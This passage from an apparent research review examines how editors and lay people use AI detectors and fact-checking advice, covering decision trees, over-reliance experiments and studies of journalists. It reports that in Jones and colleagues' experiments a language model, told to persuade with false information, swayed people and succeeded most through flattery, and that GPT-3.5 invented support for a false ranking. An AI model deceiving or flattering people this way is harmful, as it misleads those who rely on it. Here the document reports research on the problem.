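The formula for the tree assumes that people and software err independently, so that a tie-breaker is as accurate on disputed items as on any others. This was not true in the ten datasets. The tie-breaker was right 71% of the time when the software was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the reverse was true, probably because some items mislead both people and software. With these rates, the tree in the worked example gets about 796 items right instead of 826, which is no better than the software alone.

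*The hybrid confirmation tree* shows the same limit in real data. In each of six datasets, including one on deepfakes, the tree was more accurate than a vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but less accurate than the software alone.

The best test of whether people and models make the same mistakes about images from today's generators comes from legal research. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 lay people and four general-purpose AI models the same real and synthetic photographs, of the sort that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. The people's mistakes were weakly correlated with each model's (0.26 to 0.34, where 1 means erring on exactly the same pictures), while the models' mistakes were strongly correlated with each other (0.66 to 0.84). A person's opinion therefore adds more to a model's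 judgement than a second model's opinion does.

Pairing people with a model may still not help enough. The people were right about 64.8% of the pictures overall, but they caught only 48.5% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the two strongest generators in the test. The models caught 5.9% of those fakes on average. If the errors were independent, a tree in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and an average model would catch about 26% of them, fewer than one unaided person would. Most people and most models were both wrong on 15.2% of all the pictures. Most of these pictures would never reach the tie-breaker, and a tie-breaker who only looked at the picture would probably be wrong too.

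Other ways of combining judgements run into the same difficulty. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deception. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78%. The researchers tested many rules for choosing between them, mostly based on how confident each was, but on average the rules did slightly worse than using the better of the two. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a similar combination scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone.

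In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success with a task close to a fact-checker's. Their software searched the web and rated whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. It rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the consistency of its answers as a measure of confidence. They used the majority verdict of several people for the 280 least certain sentences out of 1,918 and kept the software's verdict for the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the software 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The method worked because people were better than the software at judging the sentences on which its confidence was low. It would not have worked with the image models tested by Tan and colleagues, which tended to be less accurate when they reported more confidence.

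### Judging before seeing the flag

A newsroom without a spare tie-breaker can still adopt part of the tree by hiding the flag until the editor has recorded a judgement. The study by Shi and colleagues gives a good reason to do so. Unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong, while groups that saw the model's suggested answers were right on only 20.6%. The comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions lowered accuracy, but one would expect lower accuracy if people had stopped thinking for themselves.

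Experiments on whether people do better judging before or after they see advice have had conflicting results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with 240 trainee teachers, randomly assigned to three groups. One group judged classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, one saw the advice first, and one worked without AI. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who judged first. When the advice was correct, they did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

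Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such protection. They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds with software that grew steadily less reliable. The software was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, where participants who had judged first finished with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first gave up correct answers after seeing the software's, though their unaided judgements had not become worse. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing the decline without a prompt.

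Schlicker's result suggests that the tree differs from merely judging first. In the tree, the first person cannot revise their judgement, so wrong advice cannot change it. An editor who records a view but may drop it after seeing the flag is only partly protected. The evidence supports hiding the flag at first as a simple precaution, but a newsroom would be unwise to rely on this to catch a failing detector. Sending disagreements between the editor and the flag to someone else would be safer.

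Recording the first judgement is also useful for measurement, however these experiments turn out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their initial decision. If a newsroom doesn't know the initial decision, it cannot measure *r* or *w*. With a log of first judgements, flags and final decisions, it could calculate both rates once it had established which items were fake.

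A newsroom can also show editors the software's evidence without its verdict. When Jain and colleagues gave people the search results and quotations the software had found, without its reasoning or rating, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. When people saw the software's labels and confidence, they relied on it too much. The evidence helped less as participants gained practice, so experienced fact-checkers might benefit less. The approach suits claims better than pictures, because a detector score usually comes with no evidence an editor could read.

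### From the datasets to a news desk

Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results from judgements people had already made. Nobody ran the tree as a workflow, and none of the tie-breakers knew they were settling a dispute. A real second editor would know that a colleague and the software had disagreed, and might ask the colleague what happened.

The closest thing to a trial with real tie-breakers comes from breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women and replaced the second of two human readers with AI. Pairs of specialists then settled the disputed cases. Unlike the tie-breakers in the tree, they could see the software's output. They removed many false alarms, and the final results were about as good as those of two human readers. But they also overruled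 the software on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later, although in at least 36 of these cases the software had marked the wrong place. The number of cases that needed the specialists rose by 53%, but total reading time fell by an estimated 40% because the software had taken over more than half of the routine reading. A newsroom where one person checks each clip has no second reader to replace, so tie-breaks would only add work.

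Only two of the ten datasets concern misinformation, and both used software that is now old. The deepfake detector, which classified about 78% of the videos correctly, won a competition that predates today's video generators. ChatGPT 3.5 gave the headline verdicts and was right 52% of the time, with "unsure" counted as wrong. The tree's gain was 4.6 points for deepfakes and 3.0 points for headlines, but the interval for headlines runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 10, so the headline data don't show that the tree helps. The participants in both were members of the public, which is a common weakness in the field. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

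Deadlines may change the model's inputs too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, and the pull was stronger under time pressure. If editors behave similarly, *r* and *w* would both rise during breaking news. The effect on accuracy would then depend on how well the detector performed that day.

The formula for AI-as-advisor also assumes that nobody changes their mind after the software agrees with them. But when 110 people judged the same videos twice, with corrective feedback, in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), they changed 28% to 33% of their verdicts, some from right to wrong. The feedback may account for much of this, so the study doesn't show how often people would change their minds after agreement alone. For a newsroom, the greater danger is that agreement ends the checking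 too early, either because a decision tree's rules require it or because a journalist simply stops.

Accuracy, the datasets' measure of success, is a poor target when fakes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 clips are fake, a desk that publishes everything is 98% accurate. The tree looks better when judged by its errors. In the earlier example, the detector is right about 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine clips. If two people do equally well and all three make independent errors, the tree would catch 19 of the 20 fakes and wrongly reject 27 genuine clips. About 41% of its "fake" verdicts would be correct, compared with 16% of the detector's flags. The second person would need to check 180 clips. Overlapping errors would reduce the benefit.

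A newsroom can also choose which errors it prefers by setting the detector's threshold. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes the two extremes. If the detector flags every clip, the tree rejects a clip when either person calls it fake. If the detector flags nothing, the tree rejects a clip only when both people call it fake. Thresholds in between let the newsroom trade missed fakes against wrongly rejected footage.

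The model differs most from newsroom practice in requiring everyone to answer at once, from the item alone. An editor can hold a clip for an hour, ask for the original file or ring the local authority. Even the lay participants in the study by Tan and colleagues made sensible use of an "unsure" button. They pressed it for 5.4% of the pictures, and 64% of those were real, so they often avoided rejecting a genuine photograph. But their slowest answers were the least accurate, which suggests that hard cases need new information more than a longer look.

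When the first person and the software disagree, a newsroom could therefore start reporting instead of asking a colleague to judge the item by eye. In the worked example, if the second person could gather enough outside evidence to settle 95% of the 380 disputed items correctly, the total judged correctly would rise from 826 to 921 out of 1,000. To find any of the 60 items that both the first person and the software got wrong, the newsroom would also have to investigate items on which they agreed, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were false.

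## Experiments on how people use AI advice

Researchers have run controlled experiments to measure how often people follow right and wrong AI advice. The people tested were nearly always students or paid online participants rather than journalists. They followed wrong advice about a fifth of the time in some experiments and nearly two-thirds of the time in others. Much of the difference comes from what participants saw next to the AI's answer.

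### Experiments with older systems

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants. In one part, 9,492 people judged whether videos were real, then saw a leading detector's estimate and could change their answers. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people alone were right 66% of the time and the detector 65%, while people who had seen the detector's estimate were right 73% of the time. They could do better than either alone because people and the detector made different kinds of mistakes. However, when the detector was wrong, its estimate often made people less accurate.

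Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested AI advice given as a written explanation rather than a number. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and made them deliberately hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a search program. A third saw a verdict and short explanation from GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model in use at the time, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. The crowdworkers' accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanations. Those who read explanations took about one minute per claim, while those who read the paragraphs took about two and a half.

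These averages combine very different results for correct and incorrect explanations. When the explanation was correct, its readers were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people without help. When it was incorrect, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% without help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

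In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw one by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, some could click to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by people. They measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Showing everyone ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, though that difference could be due to chance.

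ChatGPT's advice did not help, even though it correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. It labelled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, called four false and gave no definite verdict on the other 13. Belief in the four mislabelled headlines fell by about 13 points. The human fact-checks, by contrast, worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines. A newsroom tool that is good at spotting falsehoods can therefore still do harm if it can't identify accurate reports.

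All of these systems are now out of date. GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, and a current model with web search would probably be unsure about far fewer true headlines. For video, Hashmi and colleagues cite detector accuracies of 87.5% to 97.5% on a standard set of deepfakes, on which their human participants averaged 63.3%. This gap is much wider than the one in Groh's study, although detectors still do badly on videos from unfamiliar generators.

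The accuracy figures from these early experiments are therefore a poor guide to how accurate today's tools are. People's responses to wrong advice may have changed less. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they also write more fluently, which could make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

### When people accept wrong advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn from experience which advisers to trust only if someone tells them when the adviser was wrong. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information. It was right in all of the first four conversations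 for some participants and wrong in all four for others.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

Feedback didn't always protect people either. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed a final question they had felt especially unsure about. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, although the instructions had warned that it might be incorrect. Advisers in this experiment were also about as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones.

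Many newsrooms resemble the version without feedback, since editors rarely find out when a clip was wrongly rejected. An editor could therefore use a poor detector for months without learning to distrust it. Investigating a sample of past flags and telling editors the results would give them that feedback.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure to learn. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand, including the errors. Half began with three wrong figures and half with three right ones, but this made no difference to how well they judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have held firm views about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh. Jones's results suggest another explanation,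 which is that nobody told Beck's participants which figures were wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth didn't improve accuracy either.

The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Editors are likely to have the same difficulty with an AI verdict on an unfamiliar subject. An editor can easily check a quoted unemployment rate against a table, but has to know the subject to notice that the table defines unemployment differently.

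Beck and colleagues also required some participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. If a newsroom required editors to justify in writing each decision to overrule a flag, they would probably overrule fewer flags, both good and bad.

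### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help people reject bad advice by exposing bad reasoning. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested two kinds of explanation with 208 online participants. Each participant saw eight claims taken from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw no explanation. Another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between two documents. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

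Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had originally asked whether each claim was true, but people in a pilot study often read the documents and ignored the AI. The revised question is closer to an editor's decision about a flag.

Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The gap between these rates shows how well they told good advice from bad. It was 37 percentage points without an explanation, 37 with reasons for the verdict and 39 with reasons for the uncertainty, and neither kind of explanation made a reliable difference.

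Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, found that explanations made people miss errors. They asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers to questions about three popular-science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. They arranged for 30% of the answers to be wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three paragraphs from it chosen by a search program, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation.

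Explanations were the fastest aid, at 25 seconds per answer compared with 33 for the paragraphs and 46 for the full article. Accuracy was 81% with explanations, 83% with the paragraphs and 86% with the full article, but the differences could be due to chance. People who read explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% of all the answers were right. The average accuracy and acceptance rates imply that these people caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 74% for people with the full article and about 81% for people with the paragraphs.

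The two studies are compatible because only Warren's participants could check an explanation, using the documents. Irons's study also prompted the model to justify each answer, although participants had read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. They had reason to expect an impartial check but usually got an argument for one side. A newsroom tool that produces a verdict and then has a model explain it could create the same problem.

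Si and colleagues showed a fourth group one AI-written argument that a claim was true and another that it was false, without a verdict. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others. Since the single explanation was usually right, showing both sides lowered overall accuracy, to about 69%. GPT-3.5 could also invent support for the false side. When the researchers asked it to defend a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it repeated the ranking as fact, although he ranked fifth.

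### Telling people that the AI is unsure

Telling people that an AI system is uncertain has had mixed effects. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT's responses expressed uncertainty about them. Warren and colleagues, by contrast, describe experiments by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance.

These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. DeVerna's team compared an "unsure" fact-check with no fact-check, and some readers may have taken the doubt as a sign that the headline could be true. The other experiments added doubt to an answer that the AI gave anyway. An "unsure" label may therefore be safer than a confident wrong verdict but worse than showing nothing.

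Warren's participants were also influenced by the certainty percentage shown with a verdict. They used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it. The percentage couldn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers had made wrong verdicts equally common at high and low certainty. Before a newsroom shows editors a tool's certainty percentage, it should check that the tool is right more often when the percentage is higher.

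### Whether showing the evidence helps

Giving people source material had the clearest benefit in these experiments. The table shows how often people followed the AI in the experiments that reported both rates or gave enough data to calculate them. The figures for Irons and colleagues come from the calculation above.

| Experiment | What people saw or could open | Went with the AI when it was right | Went with the AI when it was wrong |
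|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Explanation | 87% | 65% |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation and ten paragraphs | 87% | 57% |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict and two documents | 73% | 36% |
| Warren and colleagues | The same, with reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Warren and colleagues | The same, with reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Irons and colleagues | Explanation | 98% | 60% |
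| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% |

Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments, because the tasks differed. In Si's experiment, for example, people without any help got about half of the claims in the last column wrong.

Adding source paragraphs to an explanation removed only part of the over-reliance in Si's experiment. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. Si and colleagues concluded that the combination offered no benefit over the paragraphs alone. But weighting the results by how often the explanation was right gives the combination an overall accuracy of about 77%, the highest of any group. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

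Evidence helps only if people read it. In Warren's study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, the AI's answers linked to outside websites, and participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. People probably read more in Warren's study because the documents appeared in the same window as the verdict, although the fact-checking task may also have made them more careful. Explanations still reduced reading, as 83% of participants without an explanation opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

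Irons's figures show how well people do once they have looked at the evidence, but not how often they choose to read it, because the researchers excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open it.

Short extracts also have drawbacks. Irons's participants wrongly rejected about 16% of the correct answers when they had only three paragraphs, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text did reliably better than people with an explanation, and people with the paragraphs fell in between.

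The best display also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved as they did in Irons's study, those shown explanations would be more accurate overall than those shown paragraphs when the AI was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, but they would still miss about three times as many of its errors. A newsroom would usually do better with the paragraphs, because a missed error may be published, while a wrongly rejected answer mostly means someone has to check it again.

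### When people reject good advice

Under-reliance is also common and, like over-reliance, can result from a lack of knowledge. One of Beck's figures was correct, but recognising this required knowing that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants handled the figure correctly.

Misplaced confidence also leads people to reject correct advice. Nearly half of Si's participants who went against a correct explanation relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour of the prison.

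Under-reliance becomes a bigger problem as AI improves. If people responded to explanations as they did in Si's experiment, then with a model that is right 78% of the time, they would make about 143 errors per 1,000 claims by accepting wrong explanations and 101 by rejecting correct ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would make about 33 errors by accepting wrong explanations and 124 by rejecting correct ones. Training that only taught editors to be suspicious of the more accurate model would address the less common error.

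Rejecting good advice doesn't always do harm. Warren's participants chose more research for 27% of the correct verdicts. This counts as under-reliance in the experiment, but an editor who makes two calls and reaches the same conclusion has lost only time.

People also treat advice differently depending on who gives it. Fu and Hanaki (2026), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a Japanese news article a person had written. Some of the articles contained text from GPT-2, an old language model. The students then received an estimate from GPT-4, fellow students or experts in linguistics, and could revise their own. The researchers measured reliance with the weight of advice,

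(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A student who moves from 40% to 60% after receiving an estimate of 80% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

Students gave more weight to advice from ChatGPT and from the experts than to advice from other students. The experts' advice received less weight than ChatGPT's had in the main experiment, but more than ChatGPT's did when the researchers tested it again in 2025. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection may have shifted. The students' estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice, whatever its source.

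The students were more likely to revise an estimate when the advice was far from it, but when they did, they moved a smaller fraction of the way toward the advice. If editors do the same, a detector that strongly contradicts them will often make them less sure without changing their minds. That could be useful if it leads them to check further.

### Whether attitudes to AI predict errors

Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance in their experiment. They surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week before the task. Those with less favourable views of AI and automation were more accurate and missed fewer errors, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. These participants also rejected more correct figures.

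Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so a tendency to reject figures improved accuracy. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, the same tendency could lower accuracy, so the sceptics' results don't mean that newsrooms should give flags only to sceptics. The survey also covered fewer than half of the participants, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

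The other studies add little support. In Irons's experiment, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so people may have reported more trust because they had found little to reject. DeVerna and colleagues found minimal evidence that attitudes to AI changed the main effects of the fact-checks.

In Warren's study, participants who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often overall (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation was negative within each of the three groups. This reversal is possible only if the groups differ greatly in both trust and use of the AI. The researchers found no reliable difference in either, so one set of correlations is probably wrong.

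### Why the studies disagree

With advice, Groh's participants became more accurate than the detector, while Si's participants remained slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5, the model advising them. The most likely reason is the difference in starting accuracy. Groh's participants and their detector were about equally accurate at the start and made different mistakes, so each could correct the other. Si's participants started 19 points behind GPT-3.5, so their own judgement would often have introduced errors.

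Whether people or algorithms are better at detecting fakes can depend on the medium. In *Is this real?*, an algorithm was excellent at recognising AI-made face images, while people did no better than chance. With videos, people were more accurate than the algorithm. If a newsroom used similar detectors, letting editors overrule them might therefore improve accuracy on videos but reduce it on portraits.

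Whether people answer before seeing the advice explains less. Participants in the studies by Groh, Fu and Hanaki, and Jones gave a first answer before seeing it, while those in the studies by Si, Warren, Irons and Beck saw the AI's output straight away. Answering first did little to protect Jones's students, 79% of whom adopted the adviser's position on the final question in the first experiment. The students had been unsure of their first answers. A first answer probably protects people more when they have good reasons for it, which an editor might get from a quick search for earlier copies of a clip.

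The third difference is how persuasive the advice is. Groh's detector supplied only a number, Si's model gave an argument, and Jones's adviser could respond to objections. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations were substantially more persuasive than a single line stating the adviser's answer. In another, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

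An ordinary newsroom chatbot is probably less dangerous than the model in Jones's experiments, which the researchers had told to persuade people with any argument it could find. But the experiments suggest that an editor who doubts a chatbot's verdict should look for outside evidence instead of debating the chatbot.

### What participants could not do

Like the people in the reanalysed datasets, these participants could not call anyone to check a claim. When Warren's participants chose more research, the task moved on to the next claim, whereas a journalist would start reporting. Warren's team also hid the names of the sources. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of reliability, which is a poor substitute for knowing who published them.

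Participants also knew that they were looking for errors. *Diverse Misinformation* reports that people who weren't looking for deepfakes judged videos correctly only 51% of the time, while Groh's participants, who were looking for them, did so 66% of the time. The experiments used different videos, so knowing to look for fakes may not explain the whole difference. Still, an editor who is thinking about headlines and running order may notice less than a participant whose only job is to find fakes. A flag could be more useful to such an editor than to the participants in these experiments, because it prompts a check.

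Most of the experiments were also short, but one reported in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* lasted a month. In it, 67 people judged news headlines with images. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points. About a quarter felt they were improving. Compared with direct answers, guiding questions from a chatbot were associated with better unaided judgement later. MIT News mentions no comparison group that worked without a chatbot, so harder items or boredom could explain part of the decline. Journalists who verify footage every day may also keep skills that occasional participants lose.

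The researchers set the time limits in these studies. Warren's participants had a fixed five minutes, but an editor may see a rival broadcast the clip after two. Time pressure made pathology experts rely more heavily on the software's answer, and competition could have the same effect on an editor. It could also lead the editor to ignore a flag that would delay the story.

Participants also had little to lose. The bonus in Beck's study was 75 pence, and its failure to improve accuracy is weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could damage their reputation. An editor with more at stake might check more carefully, but might also follow a flag against their own judgement, because a mistake is easier to defend if the software made it too.

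## Studies of working journalists and fact-checkers

Studies of professionals are closer to newsroom work than the experiments on the public were, but they have far fewer participants. Researchers have mostly described how journalists use the tools and have seldom counted the resulting errors.

### A breaking-news game with a detector

For *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Saniat Javid Sohrawardi of the Rochester Institute of Technology and three colleagues studied how an unreliable detector affects verification. They put 24 US journalists through invented breaking-news stories in which it was hard to tell whether a video was authentic. They borrowed the format from Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes a situation, the player says what they would do, and the game master tells them what happens next. The journalists could use or ignore DeFake, a synthetic-media detector that the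 team had built for journalists.

In South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, Scott Morgan, the first reporter to play the game, describes an early trial held during the 2020 US election campaign. He played an editor at a large news agency. A colleague showed him a tweet from Elon Musk's real account, with a video in which Musk announced that he was leaving Tesla and named Jerome Guillen as his successor. Morgan tried to call Musk and then Tesla, but reached nobody who could confirm the news. He looked up Guillen's account and found that it had posted only one tweet.

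Three buttons stayed on the screen throughout, letting Morgan publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing. He published only a tweet saying the story was unverified. Meanwhile the video spread and Tesla's shares fell 5%. A new tweet from Musk's account then said that hackers had written the first one. Morgan eventually agreed to report the hack. He was right, but he still hadn't spoken to anyone at the company and felt he had made a good guess.

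Two more scenarios involved possibly fake videos, one of Anthony Fauci talking about COVID. This time Morgan used DeFake, which rated both videos as probably fake. He already thought the circumstances looked wrong, so his account can't show whether the detector changed either decision.

The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* reports that journalists in the published study usually began with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources. They tended to turn to DeFake, a deepfake detector, when they ran into a barrier such as a lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political effect. A few relied too much on the detector when deciding what to publish, especially when its result matched their first impression.

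The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, had funded DeFake since 2019 and paid for the study together with the US National Science Foundation. The researchers therefore had some reason to present their detector favourably, but they concluded that developers should release such tools more cautiously and train the people who use them. This makes their finding of over-reliance more credible.

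Sohrawardi later ran the game with journalists in Bangladesh. In both countries, time pressure, the importance of the story and explicit suspicions about a video influenced how players used the detector. Players in both countries also showed automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, so these biases are less likely to be peculiar to American newsrooms. Sohrawardi also turned the game into a training simulation, but only a small pilot has tested it, so nobody yet knows whether the training reduces over-reliance.

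The game probably made players more suspicious than they would be at work. Morgan said it was easier to doubt a video when he expected trick questions, and Sohrawardi considered changing how he presented the scenarios for that reason. In an ordinary week, most incoming footage is genuine, and an editor will usually assume at first that a clip is genuine. If the detector misses a fake, its result would confirm that assumption. The game is likely to reveal less about this mistake than about the opposite one, in which a journalist suspects a genuine video and the detector wrongly flags it.

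### What fact-checkers want explained

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, report hour-long interviews with ten professionals from five continents. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. The interviews took place in June and July 2024, so the tools they describe are now old. What the interviewees wanted to know about a tool depended on the stage of the work:

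| Stage | Examples of tools | What fact-checkers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Social media monitoring, claim detection in debates | Usually very little |
| Gathering evidence | Location estimates, bot detection, document search | Which sources the tool checked, why they are relevant, what is missing |
| Reaching a verdict | Synthetic-media detectors, AI verdicts on claims | The evidence, the reasoning, the reasons for any uncertainty, the training data |
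| Writing the fact-check | Chatbots for editing and summaries | Whether readers can repeat each step |

Most interviewees weren't concerned with how claim detection worked, because a poor suggestion does them little harm and other tools may find what one misses. A Nigerian journalist had his own theory that Full Fact's debate tool picked out sentences containing figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". If he was right, the tool could miss a false claim that contained neither. Fact-checkers therefore ask the fewest questions about the software that influences which claims they see, although it can displace editorial judgement without anyone overruling an editor.

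The journalists and fact-checkers wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official data or the person who made the claim, while automated systems tend to retrieve news articles and Wikipedia pages. Sometimes the evidence isn't online. A Ukrainian journalist, for example, described asking environmental experts whether a number was realistic. For a claim like that, a tool would be most useful if it identified the missing information without giving a verdict.

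The interviewees doubted that AI could judge whether claims were true. They felt more need for synthetic-media detectors, but the detectors' scores puzzled several of them. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked the director of a Polish organisation. Another Polish fact-checker said that a score of 70% with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that a report was by a scientist with a record of retracted papers. A third interviewee wanted timestamps and screenshots of the suspicious moments in a video, partly to show them to readers.

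They disagreed about whether an explanation has to reflect how the tool actually reached its answer. Three would have accepted a simpler account that they could pass on to readers. An American journalist worried that the tool's description of its method might be made up. Her caution seems right, because a clear explanation that has little to do with the score could make a wrong result more convincing without making it easier to check.

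Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists. The experiments on the public may therefore not apply to newsrooms.

### An assistant that shows its reasoning

Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, built an assistant that offers some of what the interviewees asked for. A language model searches for evidence, writes out its reasoning and proposes a verdict. The fact-checker comments on the reasoning in ordinary language. A second model then deletes or rewrites the faulty steps, and the first model continues from the corrected text. In an ordinary chat, the faulty steps stay in the conversation and can keep influencing the answer.

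The researchers prove that editing can do better than chatting, under one assumption. Let *L* be the lowest expected error the model can reach once a faulty step is removed. They assume that leaving the step in the conversation adds at least *β* > 0 to this error, whatever the user says afterwards. Chatting then cannot bring the error below *L* + *β*, while the best possible edit can bring it down to *L* or lower. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and a real edit may be far from the best one. One participant found that the editing model had misunderstood a comment, and the reasoning then went wrong and was hard to repair.

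Only two of the five people who tested the assistant were professional fact-checkers; the other three were researchers who specialise in language technology for fact-checking. They worked on 14 claims that fact-checking organisations had already checked, with three rounds of feedback in each version. Overall, they preferred editing to chatting. They rated such collaboration 3.3 out of 5 for how useful it would be in speeding up professional fact-checking.

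The rating was lukewarm, and participants' comments help explain it. The model often relied on insufficient evidence and filled the gaps with speculation. It also confused direct quotations with journalists' paraphrases. Participants had to correct basic mistakes before they could build on the model's work.

In the larger tests, Sahnan and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it the published fact-check to work from. With its feedback, the assistant's F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.28 on one set of 987 claims, and from 0.23 to 0.32 on 172 claims that were neither fully true nor fully false. The F1 score reflects both how often each kind of verdict was right when given and how many of the claims that deserved it received it. The advantage over chatting was smaller than these gains and could have been due to chance, and it shrank with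 some larger models.

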